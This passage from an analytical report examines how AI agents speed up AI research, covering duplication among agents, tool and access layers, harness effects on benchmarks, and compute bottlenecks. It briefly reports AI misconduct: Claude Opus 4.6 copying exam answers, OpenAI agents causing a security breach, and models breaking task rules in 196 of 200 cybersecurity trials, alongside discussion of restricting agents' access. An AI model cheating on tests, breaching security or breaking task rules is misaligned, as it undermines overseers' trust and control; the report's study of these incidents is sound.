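The agents' behaviour suggests that they mostly found easy improvements. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of which changed only its settings. The contest's maintainer thought some ideas were good but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs", and would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up.

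The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their cost includes the chips for their experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the total in most runs, while the human cost covers only labour. METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the result much, since the agents had largely stopped finding improvements. The starting point matters more, because people had already been optimising this program for two years and AI had set some of the recent records. Agents can do far better on a program with more easy improvements left. Cunningham and Shetty report that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his own small training program for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which cut the training time by 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them when he tuned the program himself.

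So an extra agent may be worth much more on a part of a lab's software that no agent has worked on than on one where several already have. It is unclear how soon agents run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents contribute about a week of professional work to an already well-optimised problem, and in another that they contribute around a month. Newer models can presumably find harder improvements, given GPT-6.2 Astra's jump on OpenAI's own NanoGPT test, but METR's runs used older models.

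### Do agents duplicate one another more than people do?

Economists have long suspected that human researchers also get in one another's way. The growth economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who studied complementary research inputs) published a model of innovation in 1995 that allows for this. As Cunningham and colleagues present it, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

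where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and β a measure of how much harder further improvements become. The model makes room for duplication through λ but doesn't measure it.

Measuring λ is difficult because research effort has usually grown gradually. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n and technology at a steady rate g. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that g can only stay constant if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so λn = βg and

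g = (λ/β) · n

The long-run record therefore gives the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. If a field's staff grows by 20 percent a year and its technology improves by 10 percent, the ratio is 0.5, which fits λ = 1 and β = 2 as well as λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6. When a lab suddenly doubles its research labour, however, progress at first doubles if λ is 1 but rises by only 23 percent if λ is 0.3.

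Later work, such as Erdil and colleagues (2024) on software, usually summarises the returns to research effort with a single elasticity of this kind. Such an elasticity is useful for long-run forecasts but of little use for estimating the returns in a lab that can add a thousand agents in a day. To isolate λ, economists would need sudden changes in the number of researchers while everything else stays the same. The recent growth in agents is sudden enough, but models and computing budgets have changed at the same time.

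λ could be higher for agents than for people, for several reasons. When a lab hires a thousand more researchers, the later ones will probably be less able than the first because the pool of talent is limited. This decline in quality may explain part of the apparent crowding in the human data, but it would not affect agents, since every copy of a model is equally able. Copies also don't need months to learn how the lab works, and they have no reason to hide a result in order to publish first. Finally, a lab can copy everything one agent has learned about a problem into a hundred others, which is impossible with people.

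But copying an agent's knowledge also copies its mistakes, and copies of one model already share blind spots. Disagreement between people with different training is a large part of how science corrects itself. Different models' errors are strongly correlated, which suggests that buying agents from several companies would not fully replace that disagreement. Kim and colleagues also tried mixed teams on the web search benchmark. Those with a central coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the strong model, and those that debated as equals gained only 2 points.

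Sharing information takes effort for agents too, because each has to use tokens to read what the others have written. This is why the number of turns grows faster than the size of the team. Agents also duplicate work if nobody divides it carefully. When Anthropic's early system researched the semiconductor shortage, two subagents both investigated the supply chains of 2025 while another studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021.

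Results on repeated attempts roughly show how severe crowding can be when agents all work on the same problems. In Brown and colleagues' data, going from one attempt to five raised the share of problems solved as if λ were 0.39, and going from five to 250 raised it as if λ were only 0.16. This is close to a worst case, because the agents didn't communicate and nobody told them to try different approaches. For Gemma-2B, which solved almost no problems with a single attempt, the equivalent λ over 10,000 attempts was 0.64.

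On current evidence, agents that work on the same problem probably have a lower λ than people would. For agents spread across many projects, λ could well be higher, because duplication matters less and the advantages of copying remain. A single exponent for a whole lab hides this difference and will change whenever the lab changes how it assigns its agents. A lab could measure λ by giving the same set of research questions to 10, 20 and 40 agents, with the same amount of experimental compute per agent, and counting how many different improvements hold up when retested.

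## What tools and access contribute

The tools and access a lab gives its agents affect both s, the share of research work the agents can speed up, and m, the factor by which they speed it up.

### Layers of access

A model without tools can discuss an idea or draft a memo, but only from what it learned in training and what a researcher pastes in. A lab can expand the model's access in five layers, which the table matches to Epoch AI's six phases of research.

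| Layer | What the agent can do | Phases it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Write a program, run it and fix it | Self-contained parts of Build; Analyze, for data a researcher supplies |
| Searching the literature | Find papers, manuals and outside results | Design; the part of Analyze that covers outside work |
| Reading the lab's code and past results | Change the real code, compare a result with earlier ones | Most of Build and Analyze; Communicate; evidence for Decide |
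| Launching experiments | Start, watch and restart training and evaluation runs | Most of Run |
| Operating physical equipment | Handle samples, instruments or faulty hardware | The hardware part of Run; in laboratory sciences, nearly all of Run |

In a software lab, the third layer probably makes the most tasks possible for agents. Much of a frontier lab's code and many of its failed experiments are unpublished, so an agent with only the first two layers can't find out that a team tried the same idea last year. Agents that give OpenAI's researchers technical help also depend on this layer, since they could hardly troubleshoot the company's research infrastructure without seeing it. According to TechRadar, agents have cut the time researchers need to test experimental tools from several days to one. If "several" means three, m is 3 for that task.

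Access to files is of little use if an agent can't find what matters in them. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark of long professional tasks in eleven fields, including AI self-improvement, on which the best model scores 12 percent. In the finance tasks, an agent has to find the information it needs among thousands of files, and only one model scored above zero, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. A lab's store of old experiments may be just as hard to search.

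### Search and code on a fixed exam

The simplest way to measure what tools add is to ask a model the same questions with and without tools. Developers often do this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The summary *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives DeepSeek's own results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

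| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

The model that did worse without tools gained more from them, probably because search can replace knowledge, so a model that knows less has more to look up. For this kind of work, tools partly make up for a lack of capability.

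The comparison between the two models is loose, because each company tested its own model and DeepSeek doesn't describe the tools it used. Search also lets a model find the exam's answers online. In the Mythos test, the search tools blocked sources known to discuss the exam, and another Claude model read every transcript for signs of copied answers, which were counted as wrong. These checks can miss cases. When Anthropic (2026) improved its detection, it found three more instances of cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered that model's score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent. Mythos's gain amounts to almost 200 questions, so undetected cheating would have to be far more common than those three instances to explain it.

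The Mythos setup with tools also allowed up to 3 million tokens, with the model's working record condensed every 50,000 tokens, so the gain may come partly from longer work rather than from search or code. More importantly for research, somebody has already chosen each exam question and knows the answer. The exam can show that the first two layers help an agent answer a well-posed question, but no part of it resembles launching an experiment.

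Some newer tests of scientific ability are run only with tools. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, bases a quarter of its new index on science. Most of that quarter comes from 70 research tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, and the rest from 40 hard physics questions for which models can run code. Such tests are closer to how researchers use agents, but without a tool-free version, there is no way to tell from the scores how much the tools contribute beyond the model itself.

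### The same model in different software

A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and goal without instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

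OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises earlier work when the record gets too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model used one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is more capable than its score suggests. It also changed the size limit from characters to tokens, though it says the two limits are nearly the same for these games.

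ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later made a similar comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, testing a Standard harness against a Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Both tests used the benchmark's semi-private games.

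| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. Switching from the Standard harness to the Adapter raises the score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent at maximum effort, and from 54.8 to 99.9 percent at high effort. Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

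The Adapter also used 49 percent fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting. If the percentage saved were the same on research tasks, a lab could attempt nearly twice as many with the same chips and model.

Ignoring the harness can badly distort an estimate of how fast models are improving. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness, so the improvement under the same conditions is 55 points rather than 92. A lab's internal figures could have the same problem. The rise in agents' success on OpenAI researchers' requests between March and October reflects any improvements to Codex as well as to the models that run in it.

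These games resemble research in that an agent has to act, observe what happens and revise its idea of how the system works. It does this much better if it can remember why it tried something. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, extended it to handle combat and moving patrols, and wrote a second program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline could not run code.

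But the games have fixed rules and goals, and they respond immediately. A research team may not know whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and it can take days to find out. OpenAI also can't expect to repeat the gain from better memory, because Codex already retains reasoning and uses compaction. Outside tests that use a generic harness may therefore underestimate a lab's agents.

GDPx avoids that problem by running models in their developers' own harnesses where possible, so Claude Opus 5.5 works in Claude Code and Astra in Codex. This makes the scores more realistic but makes it impossible to tell how much of the difference between two models comes from their harnesses. Restrictions built into the models also affect the ranking. Opus 5.5 leads with 12 percent and Astra is third with 9.6, but Tamindir reports that Astra comes first without the three fields in which safety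 filters intervened.

### Why access is worth more to a better model

An agent can contribute to a task only if it has both the necessary access and the necessary ability. In symbols,

s = Σ wᵢ aᵢ cᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of research time that task i takes, aᵢ is 1 if the agent has the access the task requires and 0 if it doesn't, and cᵢ is 1 or 0 in the same way for capability. Suppose agents have access to tasks that fill 50 percent of research time and are capable of tasks that fill 80 percent. Then s lies between 30 and 50 percent, depending on how far the two sets overlap.

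The next table puts s into the task-share formula for a hypothetical AI lab. Each row adds one layer of access to the row above. The weaker model does its tasks twice as fast as people, and the stronger one does them ten times as fast.

| Layer added | s | Speed-up, weaker model (m = 2) | Speed-up, stronger model (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Running code | 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
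| Searching the literature | 0.30 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| Reading the lab's code and results | 0.55 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Launching experiments | 0.75 | 1.60 | 3.08 |
| Operating physical equipment | 0.76 | 1.61 | 3.16 |

Permission to launch experiments makes research 16 percent faster with the weaker model and 55 percent faster with the stronger one. The 16 percent figure overstates the gain, because it is calculated as if the weaker model could do every task it has access to. If it could handle only a quarter of the launching work, permission would make research about 4 percent faster. Without permission to launch experiments, no model could speed up this lab by more than a factor of 2.22, even if it did all its other tasks instantly.

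Some evidence supports the first half of this argument, that access helps a weak model little. In METR's speedrun test, all the agents could run experiments, but those on Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 achieved nothing lasting with that access. The agents in the Princeton experiment could also run experiments, but left much of their budget unused. The second half, that a strong model loses a lot without access, is supported mainly by the arithmetic. A lab could test it by giving the same agents the same research questions with and without permission to launch runs.

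The ARC-AGI-3 results only loosely support the argument. Better memory added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's at maximum effort, but it multiplied Sol's score by 2.9 and Astra's by only 1.6. The two models also played different sets of games, and Astra's score couldn't have tripled because it started at 62.7 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, the weaker model gained more in both points and ratio. Whether a tool helps strong or weak models more therefore depends on the tool. A model with search can look up a fact it doesn't know, but a model with permission to launch a run still needs the skill to set it up correctly.

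OpenAI's agents succeed at launching training runs 35 percent of the time, which makes m about 1.2 in the earlier example of a three-hour task with half an hour of briefing and checking. If launching runs took up a tenth of researchers' time, handing it to agents would save less than 2 percent of the total, or about 6 percent at the 79 percent success rate that agents reach in monitoring runs. Some launches may fail because the model makes mistakes, and others because the agent lacks a permission or because the lab built its launch tools for people, but the success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. A lab could fix the permissions and tools without a better model.

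### What happened when OpenAI restricted access

OpenAI restricted its research environment twice in the summer of 2026. The first time, in July, it temporarily shut down its training service after a security breach by its own agents, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

The July fall does not isolate the effect of access, because OpenAI also chose to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The work that continued was also unusual, since most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

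The August restriction is easier to interpret. On 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips used for Astra fell by 59.2 percent and the number used for other models rose by 17.2 percent. The rise offset about 85 percent of the fall, so the other models must have started with about three times as many chips as Astra. This implies roughly the following change for every 100 chips.

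| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Total chip use fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI infers that researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, and its researchers reported the same. Restricting one use of chips leaves few of them idle if researchers have other experiments waiting.

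The lab could still have lost much more than 2 percent of the value of this research. Researchers had chosen to use those chips for Astra, so the work that replaced it was probably their second choice. If every chip had been equally valuable before, the loss would be 2 percent if the replacement work was just as good, about 9 percent if it was worth half as much per chip, and 15 percent if it was worthless. One week of data also can't show whether researchers later found better uses for the chips or got Astra running again in the more secure environments.

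The August restriction also limited where people could experiment on one model, and OpenAI's figures don't show whether research agents lost any access. Those figures are better evidence of how easily a lab can redirect compute than of how much agents need permission to launch runs.

Later in the year, OpenAI halted work on its most capable models again after another security incident. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred during frontier-model training. Part of the rise in researchers' spending on agents between September and October may therefore be a recovery from the halt. A model trained without internet access could still search the literature once finished, though it might have had less practice at it.

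Restricting agents slows research more as models improve. In the invented lab, withdrawing permission to launch experiments slows research by 14 percent with the weaker model and by 36 percent with the stronger one. But there are still strong reasons to restrict agents. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir. A lab might compromise by letting agents prepare experiments and having a person approve each launch.

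### Waiting time and laboratory science

The cost of that compromise depends on how long an experiment takes. One round of research lasts

T = t_prepare + t_wait + t_run

where the terms are the time to prepare the experiment, the wait for a person and the experiment itself. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to change a program and a trial takes 50. If the agent can launch trials itself, it completes 24 rounds a day. If it waits an average of three hours for approval, it completes six. With a training run that takes three days, the same wait lengthens each round by only about 4 percent. A lab could therefore let agents launch short, cheap trials freely and require approval for long ones, and lose little time.

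In laboratory science, many experiments are slow because the physical process itself is slow. Suppose a biologist has to grow cells for three days before measuring them. It takes 12 hours on average for a technician to become available, and preparing the samples takes the technician another four. If an agent designs the experiment in 10 minutes, each round takes about 88 hours. If the agent can also control a robot that is always available and prepares the samples in an hour, a round takes about 73 hours, which makes research 1.2 times as fast. In the software example, removing a much shorter wait made research four times as fast. A more capable agent could shorten the 10 minutes of design but not the three days of growth.

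An automated laboratory can gain more by running many samples at once. If the robot prepares ten times as many samples as the technician, each round yields more information. Crowding applies here as well, so at λ = 0.5, ten times the samples would be worth about three times as much. Extra samples also can't fully replace further rounds, because the best design for the next experiment often depends on the results of the last.

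Capability then matters mainly because it can reduce the number of rounds an agent needs. An agent that reaches an answer in five rounds instead of ten saves about 15 days in this laboratory, but only five hours in the software lab with one-hour rounds. ARC-AGI-3 scores similarly depend on how many actions an agent takes. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the median person who completed it. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. It isn't known whether the advantage carries over to experiments with noisy measurements and contaminated samples.

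Current agent benchmarks provide little evidence on what access to a laboratory contributes, even when they cover the natural sciences. GDPx includes biology and materials science but limits each task to eight hours, which rules out experiments that take days. Artificial Analysis's research tasks take place entirely in a terminal. A high score on either would show that an agent can do the computing that laboratory scientists need, but that may be only a small part of the work in a field where most of the time goes to preparing samples and waiting for results.

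## How compute for experiments limits research

An agent with permission to launch experiments still needs chips to run them on. No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a model's design or training data will improve it, so researchers have to test the change by training a model. A result from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

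Other ideas look useless until the model is large enough. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or training it to reason before it answers, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Both became very important for models on the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone could have had either idea years earlier, but they would have needed a larger model to find out that it worked.

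A lab that adds agents without adding chips may produce ideas faster than it can test them. How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

### Where R&D compute goes

Labs spend much more compute on finding out what works than on training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares an earlier estimate for OpenAI with new figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

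| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, the totals come from stock exchange filings, but Denain and Wu estimate the cost of final runs. They convert the number of calculations used to train each released model into dollars, using assumptions about chip rental prices and how efficiently the runs used the chips. One MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 percent of that company's training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to the other two.

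OpenAI spent the remaining 90 percent or so partly on experiments, but also on generating synthetic training data and training models it never released. Dollar figures also overstate how much computing the experiments did, because chips sit idle more often between trial runs, or when a job fails, than during a final run.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though both are behind the frontier and might be expected to skip most of this work by copying what the leaders have found. Companies apparently still have a lot to test after learning that something works elsewhere.

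The OpenAI figure dates from before agents did much research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026. There is no comparable estimate of how it now divides its research compute between final runs, experiments and agents.

### Labour and compute in one formula

The simple model of research output left out experiment compute. Economists often combine two inputs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

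R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

L is research labour from people and agents, E is experiment compute, and R is research output before any loss to crowding. All three are measured relative to their present levels, so L = E = 1 gives R = 1. The weight a is the elasticity of output with respect to labour at that point. As before, σ measures how easily one input can replace another, but the inputs are now labour and experiment compute instead of research tasks. When σ = 1, the formula becomes R = L^a · E^(1−a).

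Suppose a is 0.5 and a lab gets 100 times as much labour with the same chips for experiments. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. If σ is 1, output rises by a factor of the square root of 100, which is 10. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output rises by a factor of (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Upper limit |
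|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

If σ is below 1, labour and experiments are complements, and output can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) however many agents the lab adds. This limit is very sensitive to σ. The second row uses a value of σ from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which calculates that, at that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. At σ = 0.5, the limit is only 2.

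### What labs' spending implies about σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier labs. Their method relies on prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises its costs buys more chips per researcher, and the size of the change reveals σ:

ln(E/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

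Here E is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise about threefold if σ is 0.5 and a hundredfold if σ is 2.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour in that period. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

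Research compute is the variable with the weakest data in Whitfill and Wu's analysis. Their only figure for it came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, unless the reported "training" included many runs that never led to a product.

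They then estimated σ in two ways. The baseline treats raw compute as the input, so a given amount of computing is as useful for research in 2024 as it was in 2014. The alternative assumes that experiments must keep up with the size of the models a lab trains. Its input is the number of experiments near the frontier that a lab can afford:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. It is 1,000 if an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one. If training runs grow fourfold while research compute stays the same, the lab can run only a quarter as many of these small experiments.

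The two versions give opposite answers. The table also includes Whitfill and Wu's checks with other data or methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

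A σ of 2.58 would mean that labour easily replaces compute. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Both results follow from labs spending a growing share of their research money on compute over the decade. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to researchers, and spending a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper means labs were treating it as a substitute. But frontier-scale experiments were getting more expensive, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Spending a larger share on them despite the rising price suggests that labs could not do without them.

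Whitfill and Wu note that the baseline has better data. In favour of the alternative, they argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. That argument would be stronger if the alternative had its own measure of research compute. The data set research compute at a third of training compute, so every lab has the same number of frontier experiments every year. Once the calculation controls for training compute, only headcount varies. The near-zero estimate therefore reflects how labs hired, not how they chose experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that the one-third assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

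The baseline estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. With the other method it drops to 0.89, which can't be distinguished from 1 and would, if exact, make labour and compute weak complements. The paper's other caveats apply to both versions: the data are patchy and cover only four companies over a few years, and the model assumes that all researchers are equally good and that σ never changes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

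Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 as a baseline and estimate the weights on compute and labour from spending. They put compute's share of research spending at 59 to 75 percent. If labs minimise their costs, that share equals the elasticity of output with respect to compute, so labour's weight, a, is about a third. A hundredfold increase in labour would then multiply output by 4.6, instead of the 10 that equal weights would give. With a still at a third, it would multiply output by 1.5 if σ is 0.5 and by 16 if σ is 2.

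Automated research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of research input at least doubled the efficiency of AI software. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency per doubling of input, which would be enough if agents could supply all of the input. If agents supply only labour, and labour has a weight of a third, the estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress would still speed up when the agents arrived, but the acceleration would fade.

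### Getting more from each experiment

People who doubt that compute will hold agents back think labour can make each experiment more useful. Agents could catch bugs before a run starts, choose trials more carefully and learn more from small models.

These gains have different limits. If bugs ruin 30 percent of a lab's experiment compute, agents that prevented every bug would give a one-time increase in useful experiments by a factor of 1.4. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and choosing experiments better raises that to one in two, the same chips yield five times as many improvements, and perfect choices would yield ten times as many. Shrinking experiments has no such obvious limit. If agents found a way to learn from a trial a tenth of the size, the lab could run ten times as many, and then look for a way to shrink them again.

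Better extrapolation can matter more than the exact value of σ. In the example with σ = 0.5, increasing labour 100-fold while the number of chips stays fixed only doubles output. If agents also extrapolate well enough to make each chip's experiments ten times as informative, output rises 18-fold. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to extrapolate stays the same, so their estimates don't rule this out.

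Some evidence suggests that AI can help choose experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Agents working on their own have been less careful. In METR's speedrun test, for example, GPT-5.5 made many small changes to settings. The agents in the Princeton experiment did not use up their budget, so compute did not limit them.

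Adding agents without adding chips also leaves each researcher with fewer chips for experiments. If 1,000 researchers share 50,000 chips, each has 50. If agents add the equivalent of another 9,000 researchers, each has five. With five chips, a researcher can still test faster serving software but may be unable to test a new training method at a useful scale.

### Improvements that depend on scale

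Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if the benefits of the best ideas are already visible in small models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux in the debate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to identify which inventions had made language model training more efficient.

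An earlier study estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced the components of a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes they tested made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would give a 21.7-fold gain, so the savings partly overlapped.

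They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the savings grew with size. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a compute advantage over the LSTM that rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the required accuracy rose. Later refinements of the Transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

Extrapolated to 2023 along the trend in training compute for notable AI models, the inventions they studied account for a 3,360-fold gain:

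| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Everything else | about 2.6 |

The first two depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the gain, measured logarithmically. A lab restricted to small models would have seen only a small part of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as annual progress of about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

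The second row also shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for splitting a larger computing budget between a bigger model and more data. It worked about as well as the later rule at the sizes they had tested, but became wasteful at larger sizes. Researchers have since traced the error partly to the small scale of the original experiments. More analysts might not have caught the error without larger runs.

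The evidence for scale dependence, which is the reason to doubt small experiments, comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI describes the extrapolation, across five orders of magnitude of compute, as heroic. The study also did little to measure improvements in training data and left out those in the later stages of training. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of recent progress, because capabilities rose over a year in which training compute grew little. Agents that write better training data might therefore improve models without ever larger experiments, although the value of data could depend on scale too.

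If Gundlach and colleagues are right, compute for large training runs limits progress too, not only compute for experiments. An improvement that saves more compute in larger runs reaches its full value only when the lab has enough chips for them. Even if agents found such an improvement, the lab would still have to wait for more training chips. A lab could stop making its models larger for a while. Its experiments would then no longer have to grow, and every gain in efficiency would let it run more of them on the same chips. But it would give up the capability that larger models bring.

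Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think how much compute limits research depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This probably varies by kind of research. Agents can test code speedups on a few chips, so σ may be high for that work, but it is probably well below 1 for new model designs and pre-training methods.

### Experiments on experiments

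Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have squeezed most of the value out of theory and existing data, and should now run experiments on the research process itself. They propose three kinds:

- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve algorithms.
- Test how often an improvement found in small training runs still works in large ones.
- Vary algorithms and training data separately, to see how much progress comes from each.

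The first experiment would measure how strongly compute limits research, and the second would test whether better use of small runs could loosen that limit. Ho and Whitfill admit that the second needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Until someone runs these experiments, they suggest checking whether progress comes mainly from labs with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same people.

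Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning labour as well as compute, and suggest using agents as a cheaper substitute for people. An even cheaper option would be for a lab to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labour, however, changes output too little to reveal much about σ. If a is 0.5, twice the labour raises output by 33 percent when σ is 0.5, by 41 percent when σ is 1 and by 46 percent when σ is 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase in labour would multiply output by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3, which are much easier to distinguish. Labs can run this test by giving a team ten times as many agents for a month, which few could do with people. The compute for running those agents would have to be separate from the team's fixed experiment budget, or the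 test would change both inputs at once.

### Chips for agents or chips for experiments

Outside a controlled test, a lab constantly has to divide its chips between agents and experiments. Tadepalli leaves the best division of compute to future research, but the formula gives a first idea of it. Suppose agents do all the research labour and a is 0.5. Let G be the number of chips for agents and E the number for experiments. The lab gets the most research done when moving one more chip in either direction would not raise output, which happens at

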